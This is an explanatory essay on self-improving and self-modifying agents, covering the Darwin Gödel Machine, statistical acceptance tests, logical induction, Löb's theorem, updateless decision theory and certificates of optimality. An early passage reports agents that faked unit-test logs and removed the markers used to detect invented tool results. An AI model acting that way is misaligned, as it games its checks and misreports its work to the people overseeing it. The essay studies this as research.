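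Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the best agent's lineage included agents that scored worse than their parents. A rule that accepted only higher scores would have discarded them. Schmidhuber's machine could accept such a step, because its utility function counts a rewrite's later effects, but it would need a proof in advance. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors listed in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with an estimate of this long-term value, based on a whole clade, meaning an agent together with its descendants.

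The Darwin Gödel Machine certifies nothing about future tasks. Zhang and colleagues call it a key assumption that an agent with a better benchmark score is better at writing code, and therefore at improving itself. Sakana AI found cases where the score did not track the goal. One agent faked a log of unit tests that it had never run, and later took the log as evidence that its changes had passed. When the researchers rewarded agents for not inventing tool results, some removed the markers that the scoring function used to detect invented results, and one of these agents got a perfect score. The researchers caught this because the archive records every change.

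This system could rewrite only part of itself because its rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, also make the modification procedure editable.

### Bounding the share of bad rewrites

A benchmark score can rise by luck, but statistical tests can limit how often a rewrite is accepted for that reason. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical certificate of improvement on a specified objective, and spreads a fixed allowance of risk over the whole series of rewrites. The paper presents this as a weaker guarantee than a formal proof.

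Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, observe that limiting the chance of even one bad rewrite can block many good ones. Their method, TRUST, limits the proportion of bad rewrites among those it accepts. A rewrite counts as bad if it lowers the agent's average score by at least ε, a tolerance chosen in advance. The guarantee is:

*The expected share of bad rewrites among all accepted rewrites is at most q.*

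TRUST tests each proposed rewrite by comparing the new and old versions on a series of tasks and keeping a running measure of evidence. The measure starts at 1, rises when the new version does well and falls when it does badly. If the rewrite is bad, the expected value of this measure never exceeds 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. TRUST accepts the rewrite when the measure reaches a required level. A language model helps set that level by rating how promising the proposal looks, but it must do so before the test and within the overall error budget.

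Reusing test tasks can make a bad rewrite look good, because an agent that has learned from earlier results may propose changes that suit those particular tasks. TRUST corrects for this bias. The guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, which is the main assumption.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with two language models. When they accepted every rewrite with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted rewrites were no better than the version they replaced. With TRUST, the average was 2.78%. The largest drop from an earlier peak averaged 4.963 percentage points without TRUST and 0.047 with it.

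Like the relaxed target theorem, TRUST with a positive ε certifies only that a rewrite is not much worse, not that it is better. Losses smaller than ε do not count as bad, so they could add up over several rewrites. The guarantee also covers only average scores on one distribution of tasks, whereas a proof of the target theorem would cover the machine's entire expected future.

### No automatic gate gets every decision right

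Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any program could correctly judge all proposed rewrites. They use a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise it scores 0. Replacing p with q is an improvement if q scores higher. A *gate* is a program that examines p and q and always halts with a decision to accept or reject. The theorem states that no gate accepts every improvement and nothing else:

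1. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so p scores 0.
2. Let q be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q. If the gate accepts, q outputs 0. If the gate rejects, q outputs 1.
3. If the gate accepts, q scores 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement.
4. If the gate rejects, q scores 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement.

Like an agent with the chicken rule, q does the opposite of what another procedure concludes about it. The result extends to any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. A gate that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, whenever the list contains one, fails for a similar reason. Randomness does not help either. If a gate errs with probability at most 1/3, a deterministic program can try all the gate's coin flips and take the majority answer.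 That program would be a perfect gate, which the result rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to construct, but q still exists.

The theorem rules out only having both guarantees at once. A gate can avoid accepting any bad rewrite by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good one by accepting everything. Moser and colleagues place the Gödel machine between these extremes, as a gate that accepts only proved improvements and so misses infinitely many real ones.

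Their score also gives a clear example of a threshold that is easier to certify than an improvement. If q scores 1, we can prove this by running q for long enough, so every true statement of the form "q scores at least 1" has a proof. To prove that q improves on p, we must also prove that p scores 0. If p runs forever, no finite run can show this, and for some such programs a given sound theory cannot prove it.

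The guarantees return if the gate considers a limited number of proposals, allows a limited time to generate each one, and counts only what a program outputs within T steps. It can then run every proposal and find an improvement in this time-limited score whenever one exists. The troublesome program q no longer works, because it would have to run the entire gate, which takes more than T steps. Moser and colleagues formalised this result and the two main impossibility theorems in Lean.

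The time-limited score can still rise while the true score falls. For example, a program may solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another that was slow but correct. The gate accepts every update, and after five of them both scores are 5. This can happen even if the proposals neither refer to the gate nor exploit it. Periodic retests with a longer limit would reveal the loss, but Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the loss can grow if the program making the proposals adapts to the test schedule.

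## Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs

Statistical methods that replace a Gödel machine's proofs test a rewrite instead. An agent can also assign probabilities to the possible answers to questions that proof-based agents try to settle, such as whether PA is consistent or what the agent's own code will do. It can then act on its best estimate when it has no proof. Such an agent avoids the Löbian obstacle, but it still has trouble evaluating the actions it does not take.

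### Prices for unproved sentences

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for uncertainty about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must therefore be certain of every theorem, including those that nobody has proved yet.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that avoids this requirement. The algorithm assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them each day, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices, so a probability of 60% is a price of 60 cents for a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. Traders buy and sell at these prices, using strategies that a program can compute in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay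 below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is any sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

The algorithm finds these prices by anticipating the traders' orders. Orders must change continuously with the price, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. The algorithm combines more traders each day and sets prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. It is far too slow to use, and most of its guarantees concern the long run.

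For any computable function f, however fast it grows, a logical inductor working from PA is almost certain by day n, for large n, that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. But its probability for "PA is consistent" converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, which need not be high. This matters in the earlier universe where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and action 2 yields 10 if it is not. An agent with a logical inductor can at least compare the two expected payoffs there, but it prefers action 1, the right action, only if its probability for consistency is above one half.

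### Löb's theorem without certainty

Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. To see why, say that a system "believes" a sentence if it gives the sentence a probability of at least 0.9, and let F be a contradiction.

1. The system proves "not F", and can prove that it gives "not F" a probability close to 1.
2. It can prove that its probabilities for F and "not F" add up to 1.
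3. It can therefore prove that it does not believe F.
4. So it proves "if the system believes F, then F", because the antecedent is refutable.

If Löb's theorem applied to belief, the system would now prove F. PA, if it is consistent, cannot take the corresponding third step for provability. For belief, the usual derivation of Löb's theorem fails at D3, because a system that gives P a probability of at least 0.9 may be almost certain only of something slightly weaker, such as that it gives P at least 0.89.

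A logical inductor can trust its later judgements. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, roughly, that if it learned that it would later give a sentence a probability above 95%, it would already give that sentence about 95% or more. A proof-based parent could not similarly infer P from "my successor will prove P".

This trust has to be approximate. A sentence can be true exactly when the inductor gives it a probability below 80% on a certain day. If its price that day were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would buy it, and if the price were clearly above 80 cents, the sentence would be false and they would sell. For a series of such sentences, the prices settle so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether they are above or below it.

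*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post about an earlier system, cautions that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone had developed a computable version and worked through the case of a self-modifying agent. Logical induction provided a computable system, but not an analysis of a self-modifying agent.

Giving up Löb's theorem also removes the proof that two FairBots cooperate. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* considers a replacement that Critch had written about. Payor's Lemma states that if □(□P → P) → P is provable, so is P:

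1. P → (□P → P), which is true whatever P is.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □P → P, from 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□P → P), from 3 by D1.
5. P, from 4 and the assumption.

Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate", and suppose each program cooperates if it can prove □P → P. The assumption then holds, so both cooperate. Because the proof doesn't use D3, a probabilistic version is more plausible. The post proposes one, with a request that readers check the mathematics.

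### Bets that never settle

An agent that maximises expected utility usually values an action by conditioning on it. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is

*P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).*

If the agent is certain that it will not take A, this ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. If the agent has a little doubt, the ratio is defined, but its value may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers going right, it imagines being damaged and the trouble that would cause, so it goes left.

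Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, showed that learning need not correct such estimates. An agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day, with the $5 worth 0.5 units of utility and the $10 worth 1. It takes the five if a logical inductor gives the five a higher expected utility, and otherwise takes the ten. With some logical inductors, it takes the five every time:

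1. A wealthy trader bets heavily that if the agent takes the ten, it will get nothing. This pushes the estimate for the ten below 0.5.
2. The agent takes the five.
3. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the ten, so it is void and the trader loses nothing.
4. The trader makes the same bet the next day.

A better-informed trader cannot profit by correcting the price, because its bets on the ten are void too. The prices therefore still meet the definition of a logical inductor.

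The wealthy trader could not keep the five mispriced in this way, because bets about the five settle every day. The agent settles the bets about an action by taking it, much as a proof-based agent makes the antecedent of its certificate true by taking the certified action. In both cases the agent's choice makes one conditional reliable and leaves the others unchecked, although Löb's theorem plays no part for the agent that uses probabilities.

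In a comment on Garrabrant's post, cousin_it pointed out that agents with a provability oracle do not need a separate chicken rule, so the problem seems to come from the approximation. Modal UDT takes the ten, but it can do so because the payoffs follow from the code of the universe. An agent that has to learn the payoffs gets no evidence about actions it never takes.

### Forcing the agent to explore

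The usual remedy is *ε-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε, so every bet has a chance to settle. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. They suggest a version of the chicken rule that replaces proof with near certainty, so that an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

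The agent also has to keep exploring. *Density zero exploration* considers an agent that explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ on step n. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can expect to explore about once in total, and a rich enough trader can make a good action look bad forever without running out of money. If the agent instead explores with a fixed probability ε on every step, it takes every action infinitely often, and the trader eventually runs out of money.

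Exploration makes the agent keep taking actions it has good reason to avoid. It can also mislead the agent about what would happen if it took those actions as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. An unpredictable theft might go well, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might excuse a single anomaly, but an applicant who stole as a matter of policy would not get the job. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, an agent that usually takes one box and occasionally explores by taking both would collect $1,001,000 on those occasions if the predictor foresaw only its usual choice.

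Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes an alternative that rewards traders for predicting what each possible action would have led to. This gives feedback on actions the agent didn't take, but someone first has to specify what counts as a correct prediction about them.

### A logical inductor that approves its later choices

The specification is easy if the agent has a formula that gives its utility for every sequence of actions, because it can then work out what an untaken action would have earned. A positive result covers such an agent when it chooses between two actions each day. A logical inductor estimates the utility of each action, assuming that the agent chooses for itself from then on, and the agent takes the one with the higher estimate. In the long run, the agent expects at least as much utility from making its own choices as from following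 any fixed, efficiently computable schedule for the next few. The comparison accounts for later actions having less and less effect on total utility.

The key assumption is that the agent's estimate for "I choose for myself today" approaches its estimate for the particular action it will choose, even if the last few actions were not its own. For a single choice, choosing for itself then looks as good to the agent as taking that particular action, which looks at least as good as whatever the schedule prescribes. To cover several choices, the agent applies the same reasoning to its later estimates. This works because a logical inductor's current expectations match its predictions of its later expectations.

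The assumption fails in a universe that simulates the agent and gives a utility of 0 for the action the simulated agent takes and 1 for the other. The agent cannot predict its own choice, so it expects a utility of about 1/2 from each action. But taking whichever action it chooses always yields 0, so the agent would prefer to follow a fixed schedule, provided that the universe keeps simulating the original agent.

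The result also compares the agent only with schedules whose actions it can work out in advance. It does not cover a successor that responds to what it observes, so it sidesteps most of what the Vingean principle requires. The number of choices handed over must also stay fixed, because handing over more choices requires more estimates to become accurate at the same time. The formula depends only on the agent's actions, so it cannot represent a predictor whose forecast varies with the agent's choice, and the agent learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

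### Expected-utility maximisers that leave themselves alone

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues sketch tiling theorems for updateless agents, which judge an action by the probabilities they had before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying on heads gains $45 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after seeing heads. It doesn't need to bind itself in advance, so it is a natural candidate for an agent that would choose not to change its own code.

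The theorems cover two versions of UDT, where u is utility and E is the expected value under the agent's original probabilities:

- UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy π to maximise E(u | my policy is π).
- UDT 1.0 chooses a separate action a for each observation o, to maximise E(u | I do a when I observe o).

The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that a policy's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron and then act as the rewired robot would have. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent decides everything in one calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

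UDT 1.0 has to trust its other decisions, and it may have reason not to. Suppose it chooses twice between a red and a green button, and receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, pressing red is worth $4 and pressing green only $2. It may therefore press red both times and get $5, in which case it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. A second theorem assumes that such cases don't arise, which leaves little for the agent to reason about.

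The third theorem derives trust from the agent's knowledge of its own decision rule. It has five assumptions:

- *Limited Self-Modification:* a self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness:* forcing a response by self-modification is worth the same as pretending to do so and giving that response anyway.
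- *Faith in Joint Argmax:* the agent expects at least as much from "whatever response the best pair contains" as from the best pair of responses it can name.
- *Action Coordination:* the agent is certain that the response its rule finds best for one observation also belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure:* the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions result.

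The proof compares a self-modification with the alternatives:

1. By fairness, the self-modification is worth the same as a certain pair of ordinary responses.
2. That pair is worth no more than the best pair.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than some ordinary action combined with "whatever response the best pair contains".
4. By the last two assumptions, the agent already expects to give that response, so the added condition changes nothing.
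5. Some ordinary action is therefore worth at least as much as the self-modification.

A fourth theorem reaches the same conclusion from a variant of the third and fourth assumptions.

This agent can approve its later choices without predicting them, as the Vingean principle requires. But Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption it relies on, Faith in Joint Argmax, comes close to violating the principle. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The agent assumes what a proof-based parent could not learn about a maximising successor.

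The expectations in these theorems are also the agent's own, so an agent that wrongly expects nothing from taking the ten sees no reason to rewrite itself to take it. The formulas require that the agent not already know its own policy, so they do not settle how to value an action that has probability zero.

Logical induction does not yet fit this framework. An updateless agent relies on its earliest probabilities, but a logical inductor's earliest prices can be almost anything. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related problem as its second obstacle, the lack of updatelessness about computations. The agent's "observations" would also have to include its full list of beliefs, and a sentence stating that list is far longer than any the inductor has priced so far. Demski and colleagues describe an extension by Sam Eisenstat that handles these long sentences,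 and conjecture that further conditions would yield a tiling theorem.

### Learning how good the next choice will be

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the strongest assumption of the third theorem. If Faith in Joint Argmax fails by at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than the best ordinary action. For an agent that faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from its rewards, the error tends to zero on average.

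One version still needs conditions on how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other. Another avoids these conditions by requiring the agent to explore, trying every combination of ordinary responses infinitely often but on a shrinking share of occasions. The agent never has to try an irreversible self-modification, because fairness implies that each one yields the same utility as a combination it can try safely. An agent that makes only one decision cannot use this method.

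The theorem only requires the average to tend to zero, so an agent could satisfy it and still strongly prefer to rewrite itself on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. A single rewrite could permanently remove a property. The theorem is also still restricted to self-modifications that change only one response. *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (Demski, 2025) mentions Garrabrant's suggestion of another way to improve the theorems, using communication between instances of UDT.

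### Which difficulties came from demanding proof

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. He thinks probabilistic results could be strong enough, and that the solutions they use look much less suspicious. He considers expected value a better way to understand agents, and would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than a safety condition for every action. He still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, where he hopes Payor's Lemma can replace it.

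He seems right about successors, since an agent that accepts a small chance of error can trust its later judgements without contradiction. But such an agent gives up the threshold certificate. An agent that acts on a sound proof of at least 10 will get at least 10 on that occasion, while one that acts on an expected utility of 10 may get nothing. An average can also mislead a parent whose successor has extra information, as in the $20 example.

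Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs can also assign spurious values to actions they don't take. Löb's theorem produces an especially persistent form of this error, and can still do so when the agent uses probabilities, as in Demski's version of Troll Bridge. The agent in Garrabrant's example makes the same mistake without Löb's theorem, because it never sees what taking the ten would have yielded. Exploration can provide that evidence, but when other agents respond to what they predict the agent will do, an action taken at random may have different consequences from the same action taken by choice.

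## Why a lower bound is easier to prove than a maximum

Agents that use proofs and agents that use probabilities can both evaluate the action they take more easily than the actions they reject. There are three reasons for this, not all of which apply to every design. We can separate them by asking, for each one, whether an agent that avoids it can certify that its action is the best.

### The agent's choice makes only one condition true

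An agent that acts on a threshold certificate makes the certificate's antecedent true, so it can rely on the certificate. It can't rely on a comparison with the actions it rejects, because every conditional about those actions then has a false antecedent.

The agent in the five-and-ten problem has only two actions and an oracle, so the difficulty doesn't come from a lack of time or too many options. The program DIMCID fails in the same way. So does the agent in Garrabrant's example with a logical inductor, although there the bets about the untaken action are void instead of vacuously true.

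For an agent that uses probabilities, the obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Benson-Tilsen points out that in a framework developed by Paul Christiano and others, this rule may give the action only an infinitesimal probability, which is above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

AIXI-tl and the Gödel machine do not rely on material conditionals about the options they reject, so false antecedents do not explain why they fail to certify a maximum.

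### One action or all of them

To prove that an action meets a utility threshold, an agent only has to reason about that action, but to prove that it is the best action, the agent must also compare it with every alternative. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make this point with chess, where a player can find a good move without being able to show that it is the best one.

The travelling salesman problem shows the same difference with no agent reasoning about itself. The task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Here are the distances between five cities:

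| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| B | | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| C | | | 5 | 7 |
| D | | | | 6 |

The tour A–B–C–D–E–A has length 5 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 4 = 24. This sum is enough to prove that a tour of length 25 or less exists. To prove that no tour is shorter than 24, the direct method is to compute the length of all 12 possible tours. With 20 cities, checking the length of one tour still means adding only 20 distances, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours to rule out.

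Complexity theory describes this difference in terms of certificates. A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. "Is there a tour of length at most L?" is in NP because the tour itself is the certificate. According to the reference article *Travelling salesman problem*, this question is also NP-complete, so a fast method for answering it would give a fast method for every question in NP. *Some Complexity Results for the Traveling Salesman Problem* (Papadimitriou and Steiglitz, 1976) proves that the question remains NP-complete when the cities are points on a plane.

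In many other problems, a short certificate can also show that a threshold can be met. Majumdar (2026), in *Universal NP-Hardness of Clustering under General Utilities*, considers dividing data into k groups with a utility of at least T. A list of each item's group is a certificate if a computer can calculate the utility quickly.

A question belongs to coNP if every "no" answer has a certificate of this kind. "Is this tour the shortest?" is in coNP because a shorter tour proves the answer is no. *NPC Pill #2* proves that the question is coNP-complete, a result Papadimitriou and Steiglitz had already published in a 1982 textbook. If every shortest tour had a short certificate of optimality, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect them to differ, but nobody has proved it.

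The claim that the shortest tour has length exactly 24 combines the two kinds of question. Whether a tour of length 24 or less exists is a question in NP, and whether no tour of length 23 or less exists is a question in coNP. *The complexity of facets (and some facets of complexity)* introduced the class Dᴾ for such combinations.

These results are about checking a certificate, and finding one can be much harder. A program that could quickly answer the threshold question for every L could find the shortest length by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which would take about 20 questions for a million possible lengths. Thresholds close to the optimum can therefore be as hard to meet as the optimum itself. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz also studied local search, which repeatedly improves a tour by making small changes, and showed that, unless P = NP, local search with polynomial time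 per step can finish with tours arbitrarily far from the shortest.

Proving that a plan is best requires evaluating every alternative, which is why a Gödel machine can accept a plan to save 1,000 people when a better plan exists. This requirement also explains why FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, since FairBot never considers that defecting would yield 3. It does not explain the five-and-ten problem, which has only one alternative.

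Optimality is still provable. There are finitely many tours, so PA can prove that one is the shortest by checking them all. The proof may be far too long to write down, but that would not matter to an agent with a provability oracle.

### Finding a proof and ruling one out

An agent can produce a proof it has found, but PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove that an unlimited search will fail. PA can even prove that it has this limitation. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (2025) notes that the derivability conditions D1 to D3 also yield a formalised version of Löb's theorem, which holds inside the theory:

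*PA proves □(□P → P) → □P.*

For any sentence Q, PA can then prove each of these lines:

1. □(¬□Q) → □(□Q → Q), because a conditional with a refuted antecedent is provable.
2. □(□Q → Q) → □Q, by the formalised theorem.
3. □(¬□Q) → □Q, from 1 and 2.
4. □Q → □□Q, by D3.
5. □(¬□Q) → □⊥, because 3 and 4 give proofs of both □Q and its negation.

The agent can therefore know in advance that if PA ever proved that a search would fail, PA would be inconsistent.

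This limit concerns the claim that no better action is *provable*, which is different from the claim that no better action *exists*. Either claim can be true when the other is false.

- In the universe where action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and action 2 pays 5, the agent takes action 2. PA cannot prove that action 1 pays more than 5, yet it would have paid 10.
- When a threshold agent checks the ten-dollar bill first and takes it, PA also proves the vacuous certificate "A() = 5 → U() ≥ 1,000,000". On paper the five now looks far better, but the bill is still worth $5.

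*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* describes its notion of optimality as relative to the agent's formal system, because the agent returns whichever action the system proves optimal, if there is one.

Modal UDT, which never compares conditionals, can choose correctly without being able to prove that it did, because it cannot prove that its failed searches fail. Even the escalating version, which can prove that its earlier searches failed, cannot prove in its current theory that its current search will fail. AIXI-tl has a similar difficulty because it cannot approach the best achievable expected reward from above.

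### When an upper limit meets a lower bound

An agent can avoid all three difficulties if it can prove an upper limit on utility from the universe's code alone, without relying on what it will choose. If one action provably reaches that limit, no other action can do better.

In the five-and-ten problem, write U(x) for the universe's program with every call to A() replaced by x, where x is either 5 or 10:

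1. U(5) = 5 and U(10) = 10, from the code.
2. So U(x) ≤ 10 for both values of x.
3. A() = 10 → U() = 10, also from the code.
4. The agent takes the ten and receives 10.
5. By line 2, neither action could have given more than 10.

This argument never assumes that the agent does something it does not do. One upper limit covers both actions, and the agent does not have to show that any search fails.

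The condition about the agent's choice is essential. When the agent that compares the two bills takes the five, PA proves A() = 5 and therefore U() ≤ 5. This upper limit is true, and taking the five reaches it, but taking the ten would have paid more. The proof works only because it uses A() = 5. The same limit for every action x, U(x) ≤ 5, is false because U(10) = 10.

A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* suggested a similar test for ordinary conditionals. If a conditional follows from the code of U() without any information about A(), that might be enough to make it trustworthy, though perhaps not necessary.

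The same method certifies one-boxing (action 1) in Newcomb's problem. If x replaces both calls to A(), the payoffs are 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so action 1 reaches the upper limit. PA can prove this, although the agent with the chicken rule could not certify it by comparing its conditionals.

Suppose the agent does not realise that the predictor runs its code, and treats the prediction as a separate unknown. The upper limit is then 1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes after the predictor has filled the big one. No action provably reaches this limit, so the agent cannot certify any action as optimal. The limit is still correct, because allowing for impossible combinations can only raise it. It shows that an agent that takes only the big box falls short of the best conceivable payoff by at most 1,000.

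Sometimes the rules set an upper limit on the result. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate does not need to examine any other move, because no result is better than a win.

In other cases, the agent's theory is too weak to prove the limit. No program gets more than 2 against FairBot, but PA cannot prove this limit even for DefectBot. If PA were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot, and DefectBot would get 3.

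### Linear programming as the general model

Linear programming is the standard setting for matching upper and lower bounds. In a linear program, the quantity to maximise and the constrained quantities are all sums of fixed multiples of the variables.

Suppose a bakery earns $3 for each tray of bread and $4 for each tray of cakes. A tray of bread needs 1 hour of oven time and 3 kg of flour, while a tray of cakes needs 2 hours and 2 kg. The bakery has 10 hours and 18 kg. With x trays of bread and y trays of cakes, the problem is to maximise 3x + 4y subject to

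- x + 2y ≤ 10 (oven time)
- 3x + 2y ≤ 18 (flour)

where x and y are at least 0 and can be fractions.

Four trays of bread and three of cakes use up both resources and earn $24. This plan is a certificate that the bakery can earn at least $24. To show that it cannot earn more, multiply the first constraint by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, then add them:

*3x + 4y ≤ 15 + 9 = 24.*

Two multipliers are enough to prove that no better plan exists among the infinitely many possible ones. A large number of alternatives therefore makes a maximum hard to prove only when no short argument covers them all.

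In general, let the vector x be a plan, c the earnings per unit, b the available resources and M the table of how much of each resource each product needs. The constraints are Mx ≤ b and x ≥ 0. If y is a list of non-negative multipliers with yM ≥ c, then

*c·x ≤ (yM)·x = y·(Mx) ≤ y·b.*

Every such choice of multipliers y gives an upper limit on what any plan can earn. Finding the lowest such limit is itself a linear programme, called the dual. By the duality theorem, if the original problem has a best plan, some y gives a limit equal to what that plan earns, which certifies that the plan is optimal.

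### Proving that a tour is shortest

In the travelling salesman problem, the upper and lower bounds switch roles because the aim is to minimise length. The length of any tour is an upper bound on the shortest length, and proving that a tour is optimal requires a matching lower bound.

We can assign the five cities the numbers A = 2, B = 3, C = 1, D = 4 and E = 2. The distance between any two cities is at least the sum of their numbers. For example, A and D are 9 apart and their numbers add up to 6. A tour has two roads at each city, so its length is at least twice the total of the numbers, or 2 × 12 = 24. The tour of length 24 is therefore the shortest, and we do not have to check the other 11.

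These numbers are multipliers from a linear programme whose possible solutions include every tour. The University of Waterloo's *Slice of Jeju* describes building such a programme, called a relaxation, as the key to proving that a tour is the shortest. But a relaxation may also allow solutions that are not tours, in which case the limits may not match.

Suppose there are two groups of three cities, with distances of 2 within a group and 10 between groups. The best numbers of this kind give a lower bound of 12, the total length of two separate triangles, but the shortest tour has length 28. The bound rises to 28 if we also require a tour to travel between the groups at least twice, because each crossing is 8 longer than the sum of the numbers at its ends.

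Larger problems need many more inequalities. In 1954, George Dantzig and colleagues proved by hand that a tour of 49 US cities was the shortest possible, using a lower bound equal to its length. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) used 18,312 extra inequalities and still obtained a lower bound about 963 below the tour's length of 142,382,641.

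They closed this gap by dividing the tours into cases. A tour crosses the boundary around any group of cities an even number of times, so either exactly twice or at least four times. They repeated this division with different groups to build a tree of cases, each with its own lower bound on tour length. Every bound was above 142,382,640, and since all lengths are whole numbers, no tour could be shorter than 142,382,641.

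A heuristic program had already found an optimal tour of the 85,900 cities, but proving that it was optimal took more than 136 years of processor time. The tour is just a list of the cities, while the full certificate of its optimality is a 32.2-megabyte file that took about 569 hours to check. Nearly all of that time was spent verifying that 826 unusual inequalities hold for every tour. Checking the limits for the separate cases took only about 70 seconds.

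Between December 2024 and March 2025, a project reported by the University of Waterloo found the shortest walking route for a pub crawl with 81,998 stops. The route takes just over 178 days, and no other order would save even one second of the estimated walking time.

For other problems, the upper and lower limits have not met. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* gives a tour of places around the world that is at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest. The lower limit behind this guarantee dates from 2007 and does not show whether a shorter tour exists.

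A proof-based agent can be in a similar position. In Troll Bridge, PA proves that no action yields more than 10 and that staying put yields 0. The agent can therefore certify that staying put yields at most 10 less than the best action, but it cannot guarantee itself 10 because it cannot prove that crossing is safe.

### Where lower bounds fail too

The table compares the designs, and its last column gives a case for each in which the lower bound is missing or worth little. "False antecedents" means that the agent's choice makes its claims about other actions uninformative. "Unevaluated alternatives" means that the agent has not covered every option, and "failed searches" means that it cannot prove that no better proof exists.

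| Design | What is certified | What is not certified | Main reason | Where the lower bound fails too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold agent | The action taken yields at least t | No other action yields more | Unevaluated alternatives | It finds no certificate and takes its default |
| Agent that compares proved utilities | The utility of the action taken | The real value of rejected actions | False antecedents | No action reaches the threshold |
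| Agent with the chicken rule | The utility of the action taken | No conflicting proof about a rejected action exists | Failed searches, and false antecedents in Troll Bridge | PA cannot prove that crossing the bridge is safe |
| Modal UDT | The utility of the action taken, unless it defaults | Searches for higher utilities fail | Failed searches | The payoff depends on PA's consistency |
| FairBot | Cooperating yields 2 | Defecting would not yield 3 | Unevaluated alternatives | PA cannot prove that WaitFairBot cooperates |
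| Parent with a stronger theory than its successor | Any action the successor takes is acceptable | The successor takes the best action | False antecedents and unevaluated alternatives | Both use the same theory, so the Löbian obstacle applies |
| AIXI-tl | No admitted program overstates its expected reward | No other program would earn more | Unevaluated alternatives and failed searches | Another program takes over before the reward arrives |
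| Gödel machine | Switching is worth more than searching further | No better rewrite exists | Unevaluated alternatives | An improvement on a terrible plan may still be worth little |
| Agent with a logical inductor | No minimum for a single decision | The value of actions it never takes | False antecedents, in the form of void bets | An action with a high expected utility may yield nothing |

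## Whether seeking a threshold makes an agent safer

Most of the designs in this table certify a lower bound on utility. Some safety researchers have separately proposed that an AI should aim only to reach a set level of utility. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for accepting any option that reaches a set level. An AI that does this, called a satisficer, would stop searching once it had a good enough plan. If satisficers are safe and proofs naturally give lower bounds, proof-based agents might seem to be safe by design.

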